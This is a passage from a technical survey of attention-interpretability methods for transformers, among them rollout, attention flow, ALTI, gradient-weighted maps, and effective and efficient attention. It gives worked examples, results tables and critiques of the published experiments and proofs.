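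Attention rollout tries to trace weights back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of each layer and account for the residual connection by giving it half of the total:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I.

I is the identity matrix, in which every token gives all its weight to itself. The rollout is the product of the matrices Â of successive layers.

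For example, a two-layer model might process the tokens [CLS], "dog" and "barked". In the first layer, "barked" gives all its weight to "dog", and [CLS] gives all its weight to itself. In the second layer, [CLS] gives all its weight to "barked", so the raw map for that layer shows no link between [CLS] and "dog". In the rollout, [CLS] gets 0.5 from itself, 0.25 from "barked" and 0.25 from "dog".

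Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, "dog" and "barked" could each supply 0.5, because attention flow calculates the maximum for each token separately.

They tested both methods on a small transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For each of 2,000 sentences, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and the weights of [CLS].

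| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the higher layers, rollout and flow both did far better than the raw maps. But raw attention in the first layer, where each column still stands for one word, did almost as well as the best rollout. On DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the improvement was slight, with last-layer correlations with input gradients of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

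The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption. Based on the mixing ratios of Kobayashi and colleagues, it appears to overstate the contribution of other tokens in BERT by more than a factor of two. The error compounds with depth. With an equal split, the residual connections alone would preserve only 1/4,096 of a token's vector after 12 layers, not counting the token's attention to itself.

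Rollout also inherits the errors of the raw weights. If [SEP] receives most of the attention in each layer, it gets a high rollout score even if it sends very little. Abnar and Zuidema suggest basing the method on effective attention instead. They also warn that in decoders the causal mask biases both rollout and flow towards the first tokens.

### Adding direction

In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) replaced the weights in rollout with scores that depend on each vector's direction as well as its length. They start from Kobayashi and colleagues' exact split of the attention block and give two reasons for not relying on norms. The vectors that tokens send point in many different directions, and a few entries in a transformer's vectors are often unusually large. The norm squares the entries, which gives these few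 even more influence.

ALTI measures how close each token's vector comes to the attention block's output. It sums the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries to get a distance, then subtracts that distance from the output's size, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It sets negative results to zero and divides by the total so that the scores sum to 1. The method then multiplies the scores through the layers, as in rollout.

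With the cancelling vectors above, the output (0, 0.1) has a size of 0.1. The first two vectors are each 4.6 away from it, so they score zero and the third token gets the entire score. The shares are undefined if every token scores zero, which happens when two tokens send (2, 0) and (−1, 0), giving an output of (1, 0). In a real layer, the residual connection should usually prevent this by making the token's own vector similar to the output.

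Ferrando and colleagues tested the methods by deleting the highest-scoring tokens, up to half of the text, and measuring the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall suggests that the method found tokens the model relies on. The results for BERT on three of their four datasets were as follows.

| Method | SST-2 (short film reviews) | IMDB (long film reviews) | Verb agreement |
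|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Rollout of norms | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

GlobEnc applies rollout to norms and also includes a layer's second normalisation. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one, without using attention maps. Norms improved on raw weights in every column but did worse than integrated gradients. When Ferrando and colleagues used Euclidean distance in ALTI, the three results were 0.300, 0.286 and 0.374, so most of the gain over norms came from taking direction into account.

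ALTI does not include the classifier that turns BERT's final vector into a prediction, so it gives the same map for "positive" and "negative" and cannot show which class a word supports.

Apart from the gradients, these methods also leave out the feed-forward network, although GlobEnc includes its normalisation step. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes the network with Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the whole layer's output changes. For a single head, this change would equal Kobayashi and colleagues' norm, apart from the bias. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applies both measures to speech and attributes Value Zeroing's greater reliability mainly to its coverage of the entire layer.

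### Weights multiplied by gradients

Gradient-corrected attention can distinguish between classes. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which is g · t_j as in the test by Clark and colleagues, except that g now refers to a class score instead of the loss:

corrected weight = α (g · t_j).

To a first approximation, this is the part of the token's vector that raises or lowers the class score. Norm-based analysis instead uses the full length of t_j, whether or not the class score depends on the direction of t_j.

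*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) computes relevance scores by distributing the class score backwards through the network, combines them with gradients, and removes negative contributions at each layer. GAE, a simpler successor, multiplies the attention weights by their positive gradients, averages the heads, adds the identity matrix and combines the layers as in rollout.

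Setting negative values to zero brings back the cancellation problem. In the three-token example, let g be (1, 1). The corrected weights are 4.5, −4.5 and 0.1, which sum to 0.1, the head's actual effect on the class score. Setting the negative weight to zero leaves 4.5, 0 and 0.1, so the map shows the first token's contribution but not the second's, which cancels it.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, tested whether keeping the negative gradients improves the maps of vision transformers, which treat each patch of an image as a token. They joined a picture of a zebra to each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, then masked patches in order of their scores. Their method performed very similarly to GAE when they masked the highest-scoring patches first, but it was clearly better at preserving the correct classification when they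 masked the lowest-scoring patches first.

The second result depends on the zebra. Cui and colleagues explain that their method gives the zebra negative scores, so this competing object is removed first, which initially makes the original object easier to recognise. They also report that, on photographs with only one kind of object, keeping all gradients produced poor maps unless they added a second object or compared two classes directly.

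Comparing two classes revealed an error. A vision transformer had classified a photograph labelled "kite" (the bird) as a bald eagle. The map showed that the model used the white head, the eagle's most distinctive feature, as evidence for "kite". Cui and colleagues then found many bald eagles labelled "kite" in the training data.

### Tests from 2026

Other recent tests of corrected maps disagree, partly because they measure different things. *HiLRP* (2026) uses the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring point lies on the labelled object. On two plain vision transformers, rollout had accuracies of 0.64 and 0.48, attention multiplied by gradients had 0.74 and 0.86, and AttnLRP, which propagates relevance backwards, had 0.78 and 0.84. Gradients therefore helped on both models, but neither attention multiplied by gradients nor AttnLRP was consistently better. The test assumes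 that the model relied on the object, so it would penalise an accurate map of a model that had used the background.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) instead deletes the highest-scoring patches and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. A faster fall gives a lower, better score. On a small vision transformer, rollout scored 0.221, a random order 0.480, and Grad-CAM, a gradient method designed for convolutional networks, 0.492. The pattern reversed on MVTec, a dataset of manufacturing defects, where rollout did worse than RISE, which masks random parts of the image and observes the effect.

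In language models, the method of combining attention maps can matter more than the choice of model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared three ways of reducing a model's attention to one score per token: the mean over the maps, the maximum, and rollout. The mean and maximum agreed fairly well (squared correlation 0.67 to 0.96), but rollout's squared correlation with either was at most 0.054. Different models also produced similar attention scores, even where removing the same token affected their predictions differently.

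*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists rollout and relevance propagation as the two standard methods for transformers. In relevance propagation, the relevance at each layer adds up to the class score being explained, whereas in rollout the scores for a token add up to 1 whatever the model predicted.

The deletion tests are open to dispute. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that methods with differently distributed scores can remove different amounts of information from a text, which may penalise some of them unfairly. It adjusts for the expected information loss before comparing them. *HiLRP* reports that another common measure, Faithfulness Correlation, could not distinguish between the methods at all on modern vision transformers.

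## 2021: raw and effective attention compared on five language tasks

The link between "make" and "them" came from one head and one passage, and Brunner and colleagues wrote that the question needed further research. Sun and Marasović took it up in 2021, asking whether effective attention disregards both [SEP] and [CLS], and whether the weight then moves to words that matter for a task.

Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT-base separately on five GLUE tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other four tasks use pairs of texts, and the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), how similar they are (STS-B), whether one follows from the other (RTE), or whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Kovaleva and colleagues had also used QQP and MNLI, but these were too large for Sun and Marasović's single graphics card.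 They trained each model with raw attention for three epochs, on texts of at most 128 tokens, and switched to effective attention only when they ran the test sets.

### Fewer stripes, more blocks

For their main comparison, Sun and Marasović used an image classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues had trained to sort attention maps into five patterns, and ran it on about 1,000 random test maps per task. The table gives each pattern's share in per cent, with raw attention before the arrow and effective attention after it.

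| Task | Vertical | Vertical + diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 → 11.5 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| MRPC | 31.8 → 13.0 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| QNLI | 27.9 → 5.1 | 15.2 → 3.4 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
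| STS-B | 35.5 → 13.6 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |

On the four tasks with pairs of texts, between 37% and 47% of the raw maps had a vertical stripe, with or without a diagonal. In effective attention, this share fell to 17% or less. The stripes lie mainly over delimiters, so Sun and Marasović took the drop as support for the hypothesis that effective attention disregards delimiters. They also concluded that the increase in block and diagonal maps makes it easier to find the linguistic features a model uses for its task.

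The second conclusion is weaker than the first. Kovaleva and colleagues had considered the heterogeneous class the most likely place for such features, but it did not grow much on any task. Sun and Marasović describe the class as roughly unchanged, although it fell by 11 points on STS-B. Diagonal maps can result from pre-training. Some of the new diagonal maps may also be old ones that lost a stripe, since the two diagonal classes together fell from 22.6% to 15.6% on RTE.

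The raw figures for QNLI are doubtful. In the preprint of May 2021, they match those for RTE in four of the five classes and add up to 100.3%. Rounding five numbers to one decimal place can change their total by at most 0.25 percentage points, which can explain the RTE total of 100.1% but not the QNLI total. The QNLI row therefore probably contains a copying error.

### A classifier trained on raw maps

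The classifier was trained only on raw attention maps, in which no weight is negative and every row sums to 1. Effective attention has neither property, so the classifier's accuracy on effective attention maps is unknown.

Negative weights also make a map harder to draw as an image. If the lightest shade stands for −0.1 and the darkest for 0.4, zero falls a fifth of the way up the scale, so a region of zero weights looks lightly shaded. If negative weights get the same shade as zero, the image no longer shows which weights are negative. Sun and Marasović do not state which scale they used for the classifier, and the choice could affect how many maps look like blocks.

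The results for SST-2 suggest that the block label was already unreliable on raw maps. Kovaleva and colleagues defined the block pattern as attention within each of two texts. An SST-2 input has only one text, yet the classifier put 38.5% of the raw SST-2 maps in the block class. It may have applied the label to any map with weight spread over a broad area. The projection evens out weights in long texts whatever the head is doing, so it could produce more such maps without revealing anything about language.

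Results for raw attention also differed between the two studies. On MRPC, Kovaleva and colleagues found 32% of maps to be heterogeneous, compared with 39.8% here. This 8-point gap between two measurements of the same kind of model makes changes of 3 to 5 points, such as those on SST-2, hard to interpret. The drop in vertical stripes on the other tasks is much larger than the gap.

To separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of the tokens' actual vectors, one could run a control that shuffles the rows of the value matrix V among the tokens of a text, computes the projection from the shuffled matrix, and applies it to the original attention weights. The null space would have the same dimension as before, but each token would have another token's vector. If stripes still turned into blocks as often, the change would not be evidence about [SEP]. Labelling a few hundred effective maps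 by hand and retraining the classifier on them would address the other objections.

### Differences where there should be none

Raw and effective attention should normally be identical in texts of up to 64 tokens, and many MRPC pairs are that short. Pairs in the development set have 26 to 92 tokens. Brunner and colleagues give an average of 58, but their total of 21,723 tokens for 408 pairs implies about 53.

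If Sun and Marasović classified the same maps in both versions, at least 30% of the MRPC maps must have changed class, because the classes that grew gained that much in total. That is possible if many test pairs are longer than 64 tokens and most of their maps changed class. STS-B is harder to explain, because at least 34% of its maps must have changed class even though many of its pairs are image captions or headlines well below 64 tokens.

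Padding, the empty tokens added to make all inputs the same length, could explain this. A mask gives these tokens zero attention weight, but they still have value vectors. If V includes them, a text padded to 128 tokens has a null space with at least 64 dimensions, even if the text itself is short.

Suppose a text consists of [SEP] with the value vector (1, 0) and a word with (0, 1), and the raw weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The vectors are independent, so effective attention is also (0.9, 0.1). Now add two padding tokens that both have the value vector (1, 0). The raw row becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), and the effective row is

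(0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3).

The output is still (0.9, 0.1), but two thirds of the weight on [SEP] has moved to padding. Cropping the map to the real text would leave only 0.3 on [SEP], so the [SEP] stripe would fade for a reason unrelated to the text.

Sun and Marasović do not mention padding, but they define d_s as the maximum length of the input and state that a null space exists when this maximum exceeds the length of the value vectors. For a short text, a null space generally exists only if V includes the padding. However, padding does not explain why the maps changed least on SST-2, whose short single sentences need a lot of it.

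Another possible cause is the threshold for treating a singular value as zero. Sun and Marasović describe the selected values as equal to zero and give no numerical cut-off. A high cut-off would create a null space even in a short text without padding. Thresholds based on retained energy (the sum of squared singular values) can discard strong directions when all the singular values are similar. With 64 equal values, a rule that retains 90% of the energy would discard six directions that are as strong as the rest. The method in *Which the Eye Fears* includes a safeguard against such spurious null directions.

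Sun and Marasović released their code, which should show how they handled padding and small singular values. Until someone repeats the experiment with padding excluded and the results split at an input length of 64 tokens, the table is weak evidence about how much of the attention in these tasks cancels.

### What [CLS] attends to in the last layer

The second experiment covered only the attention weights from [CLS] in the last layer. A fine-tuned BERT classifier makes its prediction from the final vector of [CLS], so no other row of the last layer's maps can affect the result. For each head, Sun and Marasović averaged the weights on nouns, verbs, pronouns, punctuation, [SEP] and [CLS] itself over the test set. When a text contained several tokens of one type, they used the highest weight.

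In raw attention, [SEP] was one of the two heaviest types on every task except QNLI. In effective attention, it lost this position on every task except SST-2. Punctuation also lost weight, while nouns, verbs and pronouns appeared to gain weight. The weight of [CLS] on itself hardly changed.

Using the highest weight of each type may exaggerate the drop for [SEP]. A pair of texts contains two [SEP] tokens. If they have the same value vector, independent of all others, raw weights of 0.8 and 0.1 both become 0.45, so the highest weight falls although the total is still 0.9. SST-2, the task on which [SEP] kept its position, has only one [SEP] per input, but its short texts could explain the exception equally well. Reporting the sum of the two weights as well as the maximum would help to tell these explanations apart.

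Taking the maximum can also inflate the weights on words. In a long text, the projection spreads small positive and negative weights over many tokens. If these weights behaved like random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.015, the highest of ten would average 0.023 and the higher of two only 0.008. Nouns would therefore seem to get extra weight in a text with ten of them, even if the weights had no linguistic pattern.

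Sun and Marasović illustrate the shift with an example from RTE. The raw map of one head emphasizes [SEP], while the effective map highlights every mention of "antibiotics", the noun that "new" modifies and the object of "against". This pattern may reflect a grammatical link, or the projection could have spread weight from one mention to others with similar vectors, as with "make" and "them". The raw weights on "antibiotics" would show how much of the pattern existed before the correction.

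### The same layers change in both maps

Kovaleva and colleagues had also measured which layers fine-tuning changes most. They treated each attention map as a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between the lists from before and after fine-tuning. The similarity is 1 if the weights keep the same proportions. Sun and Marasović repeated this with effective attention. The last two layers changed most for both raw and effective attention.

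Sun and Marasović expected this agreement because they thought changes in raw attention should come from changes in its effective part. However, raw attention can change while effective attention stays the same. Suppose two tokens have identical value vectors and fine-tuning changes their weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The similarity of the raw weights is 0.22, but the effective weights are (0.5, 0.5) before and after, so their similarity is 1. The agreement they found therefore suggests that the changes in the last layers were not confined to the part of attention that cancels out in the output.

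They call the comparison a soundness check and take it as further evidence that effective attention captures features of the task. But the comparison gives no reason to prefer effective attention, because raw attention identifies the same layers.

### Three results for [CLS]

Sun and Marasović also checked how much weight the other tokens give to [CLS] in every layer, and again found no clear difference between raw and effective attention. They present this as contrary to Brunner and colleagues' result, and note that Kobayashi and colleagues had found only a small contribution from [CLS]. The three results come from different set-ups.

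| Study | Model | Texts | Part of the model | Measure | Result for [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues | pre-trained BERT-base | one passage of about 100 words | one head in layer 4 | effective attention | weight vanishes |
| Sun and Marasović | BERT-base fine-tuned on five tasks | test sets, up to 128 tokens | last layer for weights from [CLS], all layers for weights from other tokens | effective attention | weight stays |
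| Kobayashi and colleagues | pre-trained BERT-base | 992 Wikipedia segments, 122 tokens on average | all heads | length of the weighted vector | small contribution |

The results of Brunner and colleagues contradict those of Sun and Marasović only if one head in layer 4 is typical of the whole model, an assumption Brunner and colleagues warned against. When they averaged over all heads, the peaks they reported as disappearing were those on [SEP] and punctuation.

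The difference from Kobayashi and colleagues' result could come from the measure alone. A short vector that is linearly independent of the others keeps its full effective weight but has a small norm, so both results could be true of the same head. Both studies also found that [CLS] behaves less like a sink than [SEP] does. In Kobayashi and colleagues' data, the negative correlation between attention weight and vector length was weaker for [CLS] (−0.34) than for [SEP] (−0.69).

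Fine-tuning may also matter. Sun and Marasović associate [SEP] with pre-training and [CLS] only with fine-tuning, which overstates the contrast because BERT also learned in pre-training to classify whether one passage followed another. Brunner and colleagues point out that this task needs only [CLS] in the last layer. Fine-tuning could still have changed the value vectors of [CLS], but none of the three studies compared them before and after.

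The finding that [CLS] keeps its weight is also based on plots without published averages. In the plots for all layers, the colour scale for effective attention runs from the lowest to the highest effective weight in each task, while the scale for raw attention always runs from 0 to 1. The same shade can therefore represent different weights. Comparing [CLS] with [SEP] within effective attention is more reliable because both use the same scale.

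Resolving the question would require computing effective attention and vector lengths for the same heads and texts, before and after fine-tuning. Sun and Marasović suggest formally comparing the two methods in future work, partly because vector lengths do not require the slow matrix decomposition.

### Why accuracy cannot settle it

Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying transformers because it is "more pertinent to the model output by design". This recommendation follows from the definition of effective attention and does not depend on their experiments. Replacing raw with effective attention leaves every head's output unchanged, so the next layer receives the same vectors, the model makes the same prediction, and accuracy cannot be used to choose between the two maps.

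Comparing the predictions is still useful for finding programming errors, because any difference beyond rounding would mean that the threshold was too high or the projection wrong. For instance, Sun and Marasović write that the rows of the matrix U span the null space, when in fact the columns do. This may be only a slip in notation, but a program that used the rows would normally change the output. Sun and Marasović report how long evaluation took with each kind of attention, but not whether the predictions matched.

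To distinguish the maps, a test has to change something in the model or use information from outside it. The result also depends on which change is made. In the earlier example, a sink and two words have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the output is 0.15. One can delete a token and let the softmax redistribute its weight, or set its value to zero and keep all the weights fixed. The table shows how far the output moves in each case.

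| Token | Raw weight | Effective weight | Change after deleting the token | Change after setting its value to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 0.9 | 0 | 1.35 | 0 |
| first word | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| second word | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.097 | 0.10 |

Deleting the sink has by far the largest effect, which matches the raw weights. Setting values to zero instead ranks the tokens in the same order as effective attention. In both tests the second word matters about twice as much as the first, a difference that appears only in the effective weights. An experimenter could therefore make either map look better by choosing the test.

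Labels from outside the model avoid this problem. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) used them to compare raw attention with a score that includes the value vectors, in models trained on gene activity in single cells. The labels came from experiments that disturbed individual genes and from TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links between genes. Both methods were measured by AUROC, the probability that a true link scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer for each method, raw attention reached 0.787 on the experiments and 0.718 on TRRUST, compared with 0.587 and 0.606 for the score with value vectors.

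Including value vectors therefore does not always bring a map closer to outside labels. However, the score was a cosine similarity, so effective attention might have done better. A map can also agree with biology without accurately representing what the model transmitted. The labels were predictable even without a map. In another test, features of the individual genes gave an AUROC of 0.865, and adding the value-based score lowered it to 0.856.

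In a similar design for language models, *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares raw attention weights with weights multiplied by vector lengths as inputs to a detector of invented passages in generated text. The detector can use any information in a map, including which keys matched which queries, so higher accuracy would not prove that a map is a better record of transmission.

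One could test the recommendation more directly with human readers. One group would see the raw map and another the effective map, and both would predict how the model's answer changes when a particular word is replaced. Comparing their predictions with the model's actual answers would show whether the correction helps people understand the model's behaviour, which the pattern counts cannot show.

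### Later uses of effective attention

Few later studies appear to have applied the projection. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* describes effective attention when discussing the debate over whether attention can serve as explanation, and refers to Sun and Marasović for a more detailed evaluation.

*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) uses "effective attention" for a different quantity, calculated for RWKV-6, a language model that passes information forward through a recurrence and has no softmax attention map. For each earlier token, it multiplies a match score by a factor for how much the token's influence has decayed. It then sets negative results to zero and rescales each row to sum to 1. These weights don't depend on the value vectors, so the result is closer to raw attention than to effective attention as Brunner and colleagues defined it.

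The main later development changed the projection. Naim and Asher objected in 2024 that effective weights are not real attention weights, because they can be negative and need not sum to 1. They argued that one therefore cannot compare effective maps using the Wasserstein metric, which measures how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one probability distribution into another.

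## 2024: corrected weights that still sum to one

Naim and Asher want to use attention weights to explain predictions, and they ask whether such explanations are faithful and whether they are plausible. A faithful explanation identifies what caused the prediction. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they define this with a counterfactual: a property of the weights explains a prediction only if the prediction would have been different without it. This condition fails if very different weights give the same prediction, so they conclude that faithful explanations need identifiable weights.

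Small differences in the weights should not matter, because computers round numbers anyway. In text classification, several passages of a film review may each be enough to classify it, so it may be harmless that different weights work equally well.

Plausibility is whether people can make sense of an explanation. An attention layer mixes information from tokens, and Naim and Asher argue that a mixture is easiest to read when its weights form a probability distribution, though they did not test this on readers. Effective attention is identifiable, but its rows are not probability distributions, so they proposed a replacement.

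### Fixing the row sum

Efficient attention uses the same kind of projection as effective attention but a smaller null space:

efficient attention = A − (projection of A onto the left null space of [T, 1]).

Naim and Asher add a column of ones to T, giving [T, 1]. They use Gaussian elimination to find a basis for the space spanned by the columns of [T, 1], then project the attention weights onto that space. This projection preserves the head's output and, because of the added column, the row sum. The singular value procedure for effective attention also works if [T, 1] replaces T.

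The earlier example had a sink with value 0 and two words with values 1 and 2. The raw weights were (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the output was 0.15. The left null space of [T, 1] contains the multiples of (1, −2, 1). The dot product of the raw row with this vector is 0.85, and the vector's squared length is 6, so the projection is 0.142 × (1, −2, 1). Subtracting it leaves

(0.758, 0.333, −0.092).

These weights sum to 1, apart from rounding, and the output is still 0.15.

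Keeping the sum at 1 has the practical advantage that adding the same bias to every value vector does not change the efficient weights, because the columns of [T, 1] still span the same space. With effective attention, a bias of 1 brought the sink back and changed all three weights.

### A weight below zero

The last weight in the example is negative, although Naim and Asher state that this cannot happen and offer a proof. They split each raw row into the efficient part and the removed part and use four facts:

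- the raw weights are positive,
- the efficient part sums to 1,
- the removed part sums to 0,
- the dot product of the two parts is 0.

The example meets all four conditions. Its removed part is (0.142, −0.283, 0.142), which sums to 0 apart from rounding and is perpendicular to the efficient part.

The proof uses induction on the number of tokens and is correct for two tokens, where the removed part has the form (c, −c). If c is not zero, the dot product can be 0 only if both efficient weights are 1/2. If c is zero, the weights don't change, so they stay positive. Neither weight is negative in either case.

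The mistake is in the step from n tokens to n + 1. Naim and Asher write the last efficient weight as 1 minus the sum of the others, do the same for the removed part, and then apply the result for n tokens to the remaining n weights. But those weights no longer meet the result's conditions. The numbers for the first two tokens in the example are as follows.

| Quantity | Required for the two-token result | Value in the example |
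|---|---|---|
| sum of the efficient part | 1 | 1.092 |
| sum of the removed part | 0 | −0.142 |
| dot product of the two parts | 0 | 0.013 |

Rewriting the last weight in terms of the others does not remove it from the problem. The other properties do not depend on this step, so efficient rows still sum to 1, preserve the output and are identifiable. No correction or reply seems to have been published since 2024.

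Negative weights are likely to be common in long texts. In the earlier example, where a BERT head puts almost all its weight on one of 512 tokens, efficient attention typically leaves that token with a weight of 0.127 and gives the other 511 an average of 0.0017 each. As with effective attention, those 511 weights vary by about 0.015. If they follow a normal distribution, about 45% of them are negative.

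A row that spreads its weight evenly gets no negative weights, because it is a multiple of the column of ones and the projection leaves it unchanged. Whether a row gets negative weights therefore depends on both its raw weights and the value vectors, so one has to check each map.

### The smallest non-negative row

One can require non-negative weights directly, by choosing the row with the smallest sum of squares among all rows that give the same output, sum to 1 and have no negative entry. In the example, every row with the right output and sum is the raw row plus a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Subtracting this vector lowers the sum of squares until the step reaches 0.142, but the second word's weight reaches zero at a step of 0.05. The result is

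(0.85, 0.15, 0).

This row is a probability distribution and is unique for any output and T, so it meets both of Naim and Asher's requirements. It is slower to compute than a projection, which needs one matrix decomposition per head. The non-negative minimum needs a separate optimisation for each row, which would mean 18,432 optimisations for a single text of 128 tokens in BERT-base.

### The sink stays

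Both corrected rows still give most of the weight to the sink, which contributes nothing to the output. With the non-negative minimum, the two words' combined weight cannot exceed the output of 0.15, because each word has a value of at least 1, so the sink must get at least 0.85. The projection gives the sink slightly less, 0.758, but only by giving the second word a negative weight.

This conflict comes from the requirement that the weights sum to 1. If the values were 5, 6 and 7 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the first token would send 5 instead of nothing, but the efficient weights would be the same because the two sets of values differ only by a constant. Efficient attention depends on how the tokens' vectors differ from one another, so its weights don't show whether a token's vector is zero.

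The sink can lose more weight if the other tokens' vectors cancel. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and −1 and the raw weights are (0.9, 0.08, 0.02), so the output is 0.06. The efficient weights are (0.333, 0.363, 0.303), all positive. The sink has lost more than half of its weight, but the other two tokens now have two thirds of the total, up from a tenth, even though their contributions almost cancel. Effective attention gives (0, 0.03, −0.03), and these weights are small because little reached the output.

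Brunner and colleagues had considered both variants when they defined effective attention. They mentioned using [T, 1] to find the smallest alternative row, and possibly restricting that row to valid probabilities, but decided against it because the result would no longer be orthogonal to the left null space of T. They were unsure how to interpret a map that keeps some of the weight that doesn't affect the output, and they thought the signs of effective weights might contain useful information. They left other versions to future research.

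In the example, the effective row is (0, 0.03, 0.06). Subtracting it from the efficient row leaves (0.758, 0.303, −0.152), which contributes exactly zero to the output but accounts for 0.91 of the total weight of 1. Efficient attention adds this ineffective part back so that the weights sum to one.

For a given head and text, the part added back to the effective weights has the same proportions in every row, and only its total differs. If the effective weights in a row sum to s, the added part sums to 1 − s. A head whose output is often small will therefore have the same pattern of columns in many rows of its efficient map, which can look like a vertical stripe.

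The space of effective weights lies within the space of efficient weights, although Naim and Asher describe the inclusion the other way round. The columns of [T, 1] include all the columns of T, so efficient attention keeps everything that effective attention keeps and usually one more direction.

### Three experiments on older models

Naim and Asher tested their method on the models from the 2019 debate over whether attention is explanation. These are mostly recurrent encoders with a single attention layer, followed by a decoder that turns the layer's output into a prediction. None of them are transformers, but the projection still applies, with the encoder's hidden states as the rows of T. Each text has a single row of attention weights.

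They used four datasets: IMDB and SST (film reviews), AG News (world and business news), and 20 News (posts about baseball and hockey). Each task has two classes.

In their first experiment, they replaced the raw weights with efficient weights and compared the predictions. In the second, they used Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to train an adversary, a model that imitates another model's predictions with different attention weights. They computed efficient attention for both models. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between predictions.

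| Dataset | Original model: raw and efficient | Adversary: raw and efficient | Original and adversary: raw weights | Original and adversary: efficient weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| AG News | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| SST | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 20 News | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Naim and Asher conclude from the first column that the predictions are the same apart from calculation errors. An exact projection guarantees this, so the experiment mainly tests the program. The errors are surprisingly large for rounding alone. The predictions are probabilities, so the typical change of 0.02 is two percentage points, while single-precision arithmetic is accurate to about seven digits. Gaussian elimination can magnify rounding errors when columns are nearly dependent, which might explain the size of the errors.

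The errors also affect the second experiment. On IMDB, projecting the adversary's weights changed its predictions by 0.07, more than twice the 0.03 difference between the two models before the correction. On 20 News, the adversary was already a poor imitation before the correction. Naim and Asher attribute this to the small dataset, which has about 1,400 training texts.

### Same prediction, different output

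Naim and Asher report that the original and adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient projection. The theory does not predict this. It guarantees equal projections when two rows give the same output with the same T, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary is a separate model with its own hidden states, and it is trained to match the original model's predictions, not the output of the attention layer.

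Two sets of attention weights over the same hidden states can give the same prediction but different outputs. Suppose two words have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the decoder adds up the two entries of the weighted average. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) give the average (0.9, 0.1), and weights of (0.1, 0.9) give (0.1, 0.9), but the decoder's result is 1 both times. The hidden states are linearly independent, so neither projection changes the weights, and the two rows of efficient weights differ as much as the raw ones.

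This weakens the counterfactual argument. Two different sets of efficient weights always give different outputs from the attention layer, but the decoder may turn both outputs into the same prediction. To find weights that are identifiable from the prediction itself, one would have to include the decoder in T. For a linear decoder with a single score, T would shrink to one column. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the weights could then vary in at least 177 directions without changing their sum or the score. Projecting out all these directions would leave very little of the original map.

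### Texts shorter than the hidden states

In most of these texts, the projection should have nothing to remove. If the hidden states have m entries, length alone guarantees a null space only when a text has more than m + 1 tokens. Jain and Wallace used a hidden size of 128 for their recurrent encoder, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same settings. The encoder is bidirectional, and it is unclear whether 128 is the size for each direction or the total. Jain and Wallace's other two encoders produce 256 numbers per word, which suggests that the recurrent one does too.

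| Dataset | Average tokens per text | Null space at average length, 128 entries | Null space at average length, 256 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | none | none |
| AG News | 36 | none | none |
| 20 News | 115 | none | none |
| IMDB | 179 | at least 50 dimensions | none |

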